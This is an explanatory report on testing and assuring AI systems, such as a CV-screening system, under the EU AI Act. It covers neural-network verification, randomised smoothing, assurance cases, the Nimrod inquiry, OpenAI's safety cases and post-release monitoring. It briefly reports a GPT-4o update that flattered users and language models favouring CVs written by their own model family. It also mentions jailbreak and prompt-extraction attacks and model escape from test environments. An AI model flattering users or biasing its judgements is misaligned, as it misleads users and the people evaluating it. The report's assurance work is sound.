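Developers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

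The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it. Some much smaller networks were harder. Two of them were vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models but had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved that these transformers were robust for 123 of 200 images, with ε = 1/255 and a limit of 100 seconds per image. This 61.5% success rate is not typical, because the test excluded most images that were easy to verify or easy to attack. A lower-ranked verifier reported proofs for all 200 images, but nobody knows whether they are all correct. A language model such as Llama 3.3 70B has about a million times as many parameters as these transformers.

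The competition also used networks that Kaulen had trained to make proofs easier. The table shows results for 10,000 test images per network. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are standard collections of small photographs.

| Images and permitted change (ε) | Correct label | Correct and proved robust | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
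| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the network trained for the larger permitted change was right on 57% of unaltered images, compared with 84% for the other. A provider that wanted the stronger guarantee would have to accept many more errors on unaltered images, although Article 15 requires accuracy as well as robustness. It is also hard to compare networks by their proofs. In the first two rows, the wider network was proved robust on fewer images, but it could still be the more robust network because it may be robust on many of the undecided images.

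Verifiers are software and can be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers in the main track that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. The organisers eventually want verifiers to supply a proof with each verdict so that others can check it.

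### Randomised smoothing

A different method needs no access to a network's internal workings and therefore suits larger networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee on which most later work builds. The procedure for one image is:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma).
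2. Have the network label each copy, and use the most common label as the answer. The network and this vote together form the smoothed classifier.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower bound *p*A on the probability of the most common label and an upper bound *p*B on the probability of the runner-up.
4. If *p*A is greater than *p*B, calculate the certified radius *R*. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ2 distance of *R*.

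The radius is

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, *R* is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The guarantee holds because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The new distribution overlaps heavily with the old one, so the labels' shares of the vote cannot change much. *R* is the distance at which the second-place label could, in the worst case, tie with the first.

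A radius of 1.16 is small for an image. In a greyscale scan, the guarantee covers turning one pixel from black to white, which is a change of 1, but not two pixels, which is a change of √2, or about 1.41. If an attacker spread the change evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical colour image, each value could move by only 0.003, less than one of the 255 steps in brightness. Moving a scanned page sideways by one pixel would exceed the radius many times over, although no recruiter would notice. At a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was both correct and certified for 49% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

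The formula is exact, but *p*A and *p*B are estimated from a sample of noisy copies, so each certificate holds only with a stated confidence. If all 1,000 copies get the same label, *p*A is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which limits the radius to about 1.2 for σ = 0.5. Even if 100,000 copies all got the same label, the limit would rise only to about 1.9. At this confidence level, up to 1 certificate in 1,000 could be wrong on average.

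According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), a certificate usually takes tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, which is impractical for large models that handle images and text. Even at 10,000 samples per page, 100,000 single-page applications a year would require a billion classifications. A small page-sorting network could handle that many, but using a large language model would be too expensive.

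### Why language models are harder

These guarantees need a measure of distance, but the distance between two texts is a poor guide to how much their meanings differ. An applicant who changes "I have a driving licence" to "I have no driving licence" has replaced only one word, but the correct decision may change. She could also reword her whole CV without changing the decision she should get.

An evaluator can instead list the permitted changes. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) does this for embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. The user provides one finite list of edits that preserve meaning, such as synonyms, and another of edits that change it, such as an added "not". The certificate proves that every edit on the first list moves the embedding less than every edit on the second. It applies only to the listed edits, and someone has to decide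 which list each edit belongs on.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) comes closer to the problem of CV layouts. Its experiments used 100 prompt formats for training, 70 for testing and 30 for calculating certificates. Those 30 can support a conclusion about similar formats, but not about a two-column CV whose text the file reader has scrambled.

A language model's output is also hard to certify. An image classifier picks a label from a fixed list, so any change in its output is obvious. A language model can express the same reason in many ways, and each word it writes affects the words that follow. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) compares two laboratory instructions, one beginning "Add 2.3g of CuSO4" and the other "Pipette 2.2g of CuSO3". A certificate that required identical words would treat the harmless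 change of verb like the change of chemical. The recruitment provider could limit the certificate to the decision to accept or reject, but the written reason would then have no guarantee.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, add that a language model generates text partly at random and that harmful outputs may be extremely rare. Existing verifiers can't readily handle either difficulty. Interval methods also need the model's weights, which suppliers of commercial models usually keep secret.

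Even a proof about the model would not cover the whole system. The recruitment system may use one program to extract text from a file and another to look up foreign diplomas in a database. If someone edits a database entry, the model receives a different input for the same CV.

One of the competition's tests shows how this limits a proof. A larger model turned sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters sorted the lists into two classes. For each sentence, the designers generated variants with the same meaning and drew the smallest box that contained their numbers. The winner settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But the proofs cover only the small classifier. A new paraphrase could fall outside the box, and a counterexample could be a list of numbers that no real sentence produces.

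### The strongest results for language models

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, calculated guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's response satisfies a rule, using open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so its possible responses form a tree. BEAVER explores the most probable branches first and adds up the probabilities of complete responses that satisfy or violate the rule. Suppose that, for one application, the responses found so far that reject the applicant have a total probability of 93% and those that accept her total 5%, leaving 2% unexplored. The probability of rejection is then certainly between 93% and 95%, with no sampling error.

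Wadhwa and colleagues tested 300 prompts for each of three tasks, checking for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. Many prompts included instructions designed to provoke violations. They called a prompt safe if at least 90% of the model's responses, weighted by probability, followed the rule. For toxic text, BEAVER certified 142 prompts as safe for Qwen3 4B but none for Qwen2.5 14B. Most of the other results either proved that prompts were risky or were inconclusive.

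These guarantees hold for large models, but they are narrow. Responses could be no longer than 16 or 32 tokens, because the tree grows too fast beyond that. A one-word decision would fit within that limit, but most written reasons would not. Each guarantee covers one prompt, one set of weights and one setting for randomness. The recruitment provider would need an open model, or a supplier willing to run the analysis. The provider would also need a stricter definition of "safe", since a 10% failure rate could mean 10,000 wrong decisions a year.

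Wadhwa and colleagues had to return to sampling to draw conclusions about many prompts. They found with 95% confidence that every model was risky on at least 42% of the prompts in the email task. Nazeri and colleagues calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful response to one prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that such a bound can prove that a prompt is unsafe but never that it is safe.

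Other researchers have adapted smoothing to text. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer a guarantee for Llama 3 that covers a limited number of changed tokens. *CluCERT* (2025) is designed to reduce the computation such guarantees need, since they require running the model repeatedly. The guarantee in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) depends on the evaluator's estimate of how often changing a few characters disables an attack. None of these guarantees covers every honest rewording of a CV.

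### What a certificate leaves open

Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate of local robustness gives only the distance from an input within which the system's answer cannot change. It does not show that the answer is correct. A system that rejected every applicant would be perfectly robust by the formal definition. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes how to find regions of inputs where a classifier provably gives the wrong answer throughout.

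Mathematics also cannot justify the choice of permitted changes. A proof for ε = 1/255 would help the recruitment provider little if real scanners mostly tilt and blur pages. Cullen and colleagues note that the usual distance measures are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. The provider would have to collect real scans, measure how they differ and show that the proof covers those differences. That link belongs in an assurance case, the structured argument that connects evidence to a claim about use.

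A proof for test images also doesn't extend to new ones. The 66.0% in the CIFAR-10 results is a measurement on 10,000 images, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points. It applies to other images only if the test images represent them. The provider could avoid this problem by calculating a certificate for each live page and sending pages without one to a recruiter. This fits Cullen and colleagues' view that the absence of a certificate is currently the only reliable information a user can act on. They also advise keeping certificates from outsiders, because attackers can use them to guide their search.

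Updates can invalidate a guarantee too. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) offers statistical guarantees for automated judges, but the evaluator must recalculate them if the model being judged, its settings or the prompts change. A robustness proof likewise applies only to the exact weights the verifier analysed.

The provider may be able to prove more by changing the system's design than by analysing the model. The earlier calculation assumed 90% confidence that stripping files down to plain text prevents layout flips. To check this, the provider could put 1,000 CVs into 50 common layouts and compare the text extracted from all 50,000 files. It would not need access to the model's weights. If every version of each CV gave the same text, this would prove that these layouts cannot affect the decisions on those CVs, although the model may still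 vary between runs. The result would also give the 90% figure much stronger support. The provider would still need evidence that real applicants use the layouts on its list.

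## What does an assurance case add to test results?

Benchmark scores, corrected judge estimates and red-team reports, like the proof about CV layouts, depend on further claims about real use, which providers often leave unstated. An assurance case is a structured document that links a claim about a system to evidence through an explicit argument, so that other people can see and dispute those further claims.

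The first assurance cases were safety cases, which support the claim that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper from the University of York, lists aerospace, nuclear power and car making among the industries that have traditionally used them. Makers of aircraft and reactors need failure rates too low to demonstrate by testing alone, so they combine test results with arguments about design and operation. An assurance case can also support a claim about accuracy.

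### The parts of a case

Engineers often draw a case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Many use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a standard shape for each part.

| Part | Purpose | Example for the recruitment system |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | States what the provider wants others to accept | The system is accurate and robust enough for its stated use |
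| Context | Sets the conditions in which the claim applies | Version 3.3, office vacancies in Ireland, applications in English |
| Sub-claims | Divide the top claim into statements that evidence can support | The system rejects at most 5% of qualified applicants |
| Argument | Explains why the sub-claims, if true, are enough | These are the most harmful errors, and the limit for each is acceptable |
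| Evidence | Supports a sub-claim | The system rejected 10 of 400 qualified applicants in a test |
| Defeater | Gives a reason why a step might fail | All 400 had applied to the same four employers |

### A case for the recruitment system

The provider could not make this case for version 3.2, which rejected 10% of qualified applicants when the limit was 5%. Suppose an improved version, 3.3, has done better.

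| Sub-claim | Evidence | Extra claims that must also hold |
|---|---|---|
| The system rejects at most 5% of qualified applicants | Benchmark score: it rejected 10 of 400 | The test applications resemble those the system will receive, and their labels are correct |
| At most 5% of written reasons are unsound | Corrected judge estimate: 3%, give or take 1.5 points | Recruiters labelled a random sample of this version's reasons, and they interpreted the vacancies correctly |
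| Applicants rarely gain by manipulating a CV | Red-team report: in three weeks, five testers got 4 of 100 unqualified applicants accepted | Real applicants have no better methods and no more attempts than the testers did |

The evidence consists of measurements of applications, reasons and attacks that someone has already examined, but the sub-claims are about those that will arrive next year. Assuring the system, rather than only measuring it, therefore requires the extra claims, which connect the evidence to the sub-claims.

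In the benchmark, 10 rejections out of 400 is 2.5%, and the provider can be 95% confident that the true rate among similar applicants is below about 4.2%. But suppose a fifth of next year's qualified applicants apply for legal jobs, which the test left out, and the system wrongly rejects 16% of them. The overall rate is then 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 16%, or 5.2%, so the sub-claim is false even though the provider measured correctly.

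The provider could support the extra claim by comparing the test applications with three months of applications to a pilot employer. It would then have to claim that the pilot employer is typical. At some point the provider has to accept an assumption. In a good assurance case, it writes down the assumption and who accepted it.

The other extra claims can fail too. If all the recruiters misread the vacancies in the same way, the correction would carry their mistake into the judge estimate. A better attack method published online could make the red team's 4% figure out of date within a day.

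Even if all three sub-claims are true, the top claim can be false. None of them covers scanned CVs or an outage at the language model's supplier, although Article 15(4) requires resilience to such faults. The provider also has to defend its limits, since a 5% limit allows it to wrongly reject 500 of 10,000 qualified applicants each year. Someone reading three separate test reports could easily overlook these gaps, but someone who has to write down why the three sub-claims are enough is less likely to miss them.

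### AMLAS, stage by stage

The best-known method for building such a case for a machine-learning component is York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It has six stages, which developers carry out alongside development. Each stage ends with a reusable argument pattern that developers complete with their own evidence. If they find a problem at one stage, they may have to return to an earlier one.

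| Stage | What the developer does | What it could mean for the recruitment system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the whole system's safety requirements the component must meet | The language model must not cause the rejection of qualified people |
| 2. Requirements | Turns these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness, and validates them | Reject at most 5% of qualified applicants, and lose at most two points of recall on scans |
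| 3. Data | Specifies what the data must contain, then collects separate sets for development, internal testing and verification | Collect applications for every kind of office job, with labels from two recruiters |
| 4. Learning | Creates the model and tests it during development | Adjust the instructions given to the supplier's model |
| 5. Verification | Checks the finished model against the requirements | Run the final test on applications kept aside for it |
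| 6. Deployment | Integrates the model and tests it in place | Send real files through the live product |

Hawkins and colleagues warn of a "semantic gap" in the second stage, between what people want from a component and what its written requirements specify. In their example, a car must identify pedestrians near a crossing. This becomes a requirement that the box the model draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. Developers also need to consider which errors matter most. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than misreading it as 30, though each counts as one error. For the recruitment system, a reason that cites an invented criminal record is worse than one that gives the wrong graduation date.

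In the data stage, developers set requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men supplied 93.6% of its training data, although doctors would use it for both sexes, so the developers should have set an explicit requirement for balance. Labels matter too. Another model's errors on eye images fell by 30% in relative terms, with no change to the model, when three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote.

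Following AMLAS takes a lot of work. The process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a component that detects pedestrians for emergency braking.

AMLAS would not help the recruitment provider defend the 5% limit, because it covers only the machine-learning component and takes the acceptable level of risk as an input. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for models trained once on labelled examples. The provider did not train its language model, so it could document only its own adjustments and test data, and its case would have to rely heavily on AMLAS's last two stages.

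### How Assurance 2.0 handles doubt

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby give doubt a larger role. Developers search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case, and record in it how they answered each one. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as an audit finding that the system rejects 9% of qualified applicants. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. If all the test applications came from four employers, the 5% sub-claim might still be true, but the test would be weak evidence for it.

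Bloomfield and Rushby prefer deductive arguments, in which the claim must be true if everything supporting it is true. "The error rate was below 5% in the test, so it will be below 5% next year" is not deductive. It comes much closer to being deductive if the provider adds the premise that next year's applicants will resemble those in the test. That premise may be wrong, but stating it lets someone investigate it.

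Some doubts will remain, and according to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), someone has to accept them before an Assurance 2.0 case is complete. For example, the recruitment provider may have tested too few applicants over 60 to know how well the system treats them. It can find more of them to test, exclude that group from the claim, or state openly that it accepts the doubt. The last choice resembles the judgement about remaining risk in Article 9(5).

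One way to express progress is to count how many defeaters, or doubts about the case, have been resolved. A case with nine of ten resolved scores 9|10, which some engineers call a Baconian probability. But the score does not show how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. The unresolved one could be the only one that matters, and a provider could improve its ratio by listing trivial defeaters that it can easily resolve.

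### Can anyone be 95% confident in a whole case?

Decision-makers might prefer a single figure for their confidence in the top claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate one for a small part of a case about cyberattacks. The full case argues that an advanced AI model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm of this kind. The part they used had seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, the confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each:

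0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

Being 95% confident in the whole therefore requires 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, which works even if they are connected. The result here is almost the same, because seven doubts of 0.7% make 4.9%. If confidence in each component is only 95%, multiplying the confidences gives 70% for the whole, and adding the doubts leaves 65%.

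The recruitment case has more than seven components, counting the measurements, the extra claims and the argument that the sub-claims are enough. It is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% sure that next year's applicants will resemble last year's.

Barrett and colleagues caution that their result depends on the structure of the argument. Different lines of evidence for the same claim could reduce the doubt. If two independent lines each leave a 10% doubt, the chance that both fail is 1%. Two tests on applications from the same four employers would not give the provider this benefit, because both would share that weakness. The provider could also make a weaker claim. The same test justifies more confidence that the system rejects at most 10% of qualified applicants than that it rejects at most 5%.

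The figures for individual components often rest on judgement. Barrett and colleagues estimated them using language models instead of an expert panel, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce. But several models can share the same error, as they did when judging outputs from attacks, so a reproducible figure can still be wrong. Barrett and colleagues found confidence difficult to quantify, although they think trying to do so can improve a case.

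There is no agreed method for combining confidence, and Barrett and colleagues know of no standard guidelines for developers of the most advanced models. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can express confidence, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). A provider can make a case useful without an overall percentage by naming the weakest steps and stating what would happen if each failed. In some industries, standards also reduce the problem by setting how much assurance work a given level of risk requires, as DO-178C does for aircraft software.

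### Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel caught fire aboard a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. *The Nimrod Review*, the 2009 report of an independent inquiry, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the extract provided by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

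*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), by the judge who led the inquiry, describes how this happened. The aircraft's manufacturer took four years to write the case and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in it, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. About 40% of the risks were still open or not properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

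Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". He criticised military safety cases in general for their length and obscure language, and for giving minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors tended to check the process rather than the substance. He had also seen GSN diagrams yards long, and warned of "false comfort in complexity". Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard similar criticisms, including that railway companies relied on outside consultants and wrote safety cases mainly to satisfy the rules.

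Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the armed forces to keep them. He recommended keeping them short and writing them in-house with the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" because nobody should assume at the outset that the equipment is safe. The recruitment provider could follow this advice by involving recruiters and the staff who handle applicants' complaints. It could also begin its case with the ways the system might reject qualified people, and put the test logs in an appendix.

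This advice is evidently hard to follow. The UK's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended returning safety cases to their original purpose, as documents used by the organisations responsible for safety rather than "a paper exercise for regulatory approval". The AI Act could create the same incentive to write for the regulator, since the provider will know that an authority may ask for the file.

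### Independent challenge and OpenAI's safety cases

A provider that writes a case for its own product wants the case to succeed, so it may notice supporting evidence and overlook the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Haddon-Cave saw the result in military cases where people set out to argue that equipment was safe, when they should have examined why it might not be.

Under Assurance 2.0, developers guard against this bias by writing counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. Barrett and colleagues also want outsiders explicitly assigned to find flaws. The recruitment provider could give an employment lawyer the raw test results and pay her to argue that its system is not good enough. But appointing an outsider does not guarantee a serious challenge. The Nimrod safety case, for example, had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ.

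OpenAI has recently tried to build such challenges into its own procedures. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company wants structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It acknowledges that it is difficult to make these cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

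*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the proposed review. Another staff member looks for flaws in the case, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI has to activate a plan for pausing all affected runs.

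By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases. Under the procedures in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* had announced that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

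A dissent report is little use as evidence if its writer fears for her job, and whether people inside OpenAI feel free to challenge a case is disputed. In October the company dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

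OpenAI's cases concern dangers such as a model escaping from its test environment, rather than how well it reads CVs, but the recruitment provider could easily copy the dissent report.

### Do cases lead to better decisions?

There is little experimental evidence that safety cases improve safety. They are common in aviation and nuclear power, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes, but these industries also have licensing, inspections and accident investigations, so their safety records cannot show how much the cases contributed. The Nimrod safety case shows only that a bad case can fail to prevent a disaster.

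An experiment could give two groups of assessors the same test results, with a serious flaw planted in them, and give only one group an assurance case as well. If that group found the flaw more often, the case would have helped. But the group might find it less often, because a neat diagram can make a weak argument look convincing. Haddon-Cave quotes a warning by the safety-case specialists Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly about the "illusion of truth" that such diagrams can create.

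Until there is better evidence, the recruitment provider's strongest reason to write an assurance case is that the provider can check part of the benefit itself. If it discovers while writing that no test covers scanned CVs, it can run the missing test before release. Finding such a gap does not show that an authority reading the finished document will make a better decision.

### Where a case could fit under the AI Act

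*Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, a 2024 research proposal from the German institute fortiss and IBM Research, argues that an assurance case would be useful even though the AI Act does not require one by name. It identifies 23 duties in the Act that concern robustness, cybersecurity or safety, 15 of which fall on providers of high-risk systems. Where these duties use undefined words such as "appropriate", a provider could use an assurance case to justify its choices.

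The proposal includes part of a case for Article 15(5), on cybersecurity. In its example, certain combinations of characters can make a language model reveal hidden instructions, so engineers add a filter and refine it through testing. The case links the legal duty to the filter and the evidence, and includes counterclaims. For the recruitment system, a counterclaim might be that the filter also blocks honest CVs with names in Greek or Arabic script. The proposal also includes an ontology, a formal map of concepts and their relations, so that engineers can trace which attacks and legal duties each part of the argument concerns.

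The researchers acknowledge that people still have to write the arguments by hand, which makes the method less useful when the law, the system or the attacks change. They leave experimental evaluation to future work. Their example covers only one kind of attack, so a provider could not use it as a template for all of Article 15.

The best place for a case is probably the technical documentation required by Article 11, because that documentation is meant to demonstrate compliance. Annex IV already requires it to include test results, an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate, and a description of the risk-management system. The provider could put a short case at the front and cite this material as evidence. The risk-management records under Article 9 could hold the limits and the residual doubts, and the quality-management system under Article 17 could specify who updates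 the case. The context also belongs in the instructions for use under Article 13, so that employers know which kinds of job the case covers.

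## Does evidence gathered before release still hold afterwards?

The assurance case describes version 3.3 of the recruitment system, tested on applications from a particular period. Employers may use the system for years, and the evidence behind the case can go out of date in four ways.

### How the evidence expires

The inputs can change, which is called distribution shift. For example, applicants might start writing their CVs with language models. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) cites an experiment by Xu and colleagues with 2,245 profiles in 24 occupations. Language models favoured applications written by a model from their own family, with measured biases of 67% to 82%. If the recruitment system had the same preference, a test on CVs that people wrote themselves would not reveal it.

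The correct answer for the same input can change over time, which researchers call concept drift. If employers decide in June that half-time work counts in full towards five years' experience, the system should accept some CVs that it rightly rejected in May. The provider's test labels would also be out of date, so the system could keep its 90% score on the old test while making more mistakes in use.

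A component can also change. The supplier may update its language model, or the provider may replace the program that reads the files. Either change could alter decisions on identical CVs.

Finally, the system's own decisions shape the data that the provider sees later. Employers interview the applicants it accepts, so they soon notice the unqualified ones, but they never meet the qualified applicants it rejects. Suppose an update turned System A from the earlier comparison into System B. The share of accepted applicants who are qualified would rise from 64% to 83%, and employers would probably be pleased. The system would also reject another 4,000 qualified applicants, but nobody would report this to the provider.

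The problem gets worse if the provider trains the system on how well the people it selected perform in the job, because rejected applicants have no performance record. If the system wrongly rejected people with career gaps, the provider would have no performance data from those applicants to reveal the error.

### A sepsis model and a mammography trial

Medicine has better evidence on these problems than recruitment does, because hospitals usually learn what happened to patients whom a model did not flag. The best-known case is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, developed it on data from three health systems and sold it to hundreds of hospitals.

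*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model gave a random stay with sepsis a higher score than a random stay without it 63% of the time, while Epic had reported 76% to 83%. Epic had defined sepsis differently, so the figures are not fully comparable. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

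The coronavirus pandemic then changed the model's inputs. In a second study of the model, at 24 American hospitals, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43% early in the pandemic while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Casey Ross reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* that Epic changed the model and its definition of sepsis in 2022, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it.

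The Michigan study showed how the model performed on one hospital's patients and how many alerts its staff would have to handle, which a developer's benchmark could not show. The study could not establish whether patients did better with the model than without it, because that requires a randomized trial.

Gommers and colleagues (2026) report such a trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. About 106,000 Swedish women had their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by the usual two radiologists without it. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, without raising more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI support cut reading workload by 44%.

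A benchmark of old mammograms could measure how well the software finds tumours in images, but not how radiologists would behave when they could see its output. It also could not easily reveal cancers that everyone had missed, which the trial found by waiting for them to appear. Because the women were assigned to groups at random, differences between the women are unlikely to explain the results.

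The women entered the trial in 2021 and 2022, but the full results did not appear until 2026. A recruitment provider whose supplier updates its model several times a year could not run a trial like this for each version. It could run one trial, randomly assigning vacancies to the system or to recruiters, to learn how employers use the system's decisions, and then check later versions with faster methods.

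### When the supplier updates the model

A single update can change a hosted language model a lot, even when its developer has tested the update. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its offline tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests that decided the release measured flattery. The company thinks one contributing cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the case also involves a feedback loop. This is a developer's account of its own mistake rather than a controlled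 experiment, and it doesn't show how often updates go wrong.

The recruitment provider would face the same difficulty one step further down the supply chain. If the model became more inclined to agree with people, it might accept applicants who merely claim to meet a requirement. The provider can reduce this risk by using a fixed, dated version of the model where the supplier offers one, and by rerunning its tests before switching to a new one. But suppliers eventually retire old versions, so this only postpones the change.

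### Monitoring and substantial modification under the Act

After release, Article 72 of the Act requires the provider to monitor the system, and Article 43(4) requires the provider to repeat the conformity assessment after certain changes.

Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, in enough detail to evaluate whether it still meets the requirements for high-risk systems. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, it must also cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant. The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation.

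The article sets no sample size, frequency or alarm limit. The Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules apply to recruitment systems. The article says that deployers "may" provide data, so a sensible provider will write access to employers' data into its contracts.

Monitoring may reveal that the system needs a change, and that change may require a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) tests this definition on a retailer that buys a system to screen applicants for entry-level jobs. CERRE is a think tank, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed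 to the series that includes the paper.

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the system to assess staff for promotion, with new data and video analysis | Probably, if the initial assessment did not anticipate it |
| The retailer uses it for all its vacancies | Unclear |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications | Unclear, since accuracy may shift between groups |
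| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off | Unclear, since the risks may change although the code does not |
| The vendor swaps the underlying language model | It depends on what the initial assessment anticipated |

An employer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on all of a provider's duties. The retailer might therefore take on those duties by adjusting a few settings that the vendor made available.

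The Act's explanatory recitals do little to reduce the uncertainty. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture. This wording is broader than the definition. A new language model could affect compliance in ways the provider would discover only by testing it.

A provider that needs a new assessment can sometimes reuse earlier evidence. CERRE points to the Commission's general guide to product rules, under which manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. If the recruitment provider changed its language model, it could reuse its evidence that the file reader extracts the same text from different layouts, but it could hardly reuse its accuracy figures.

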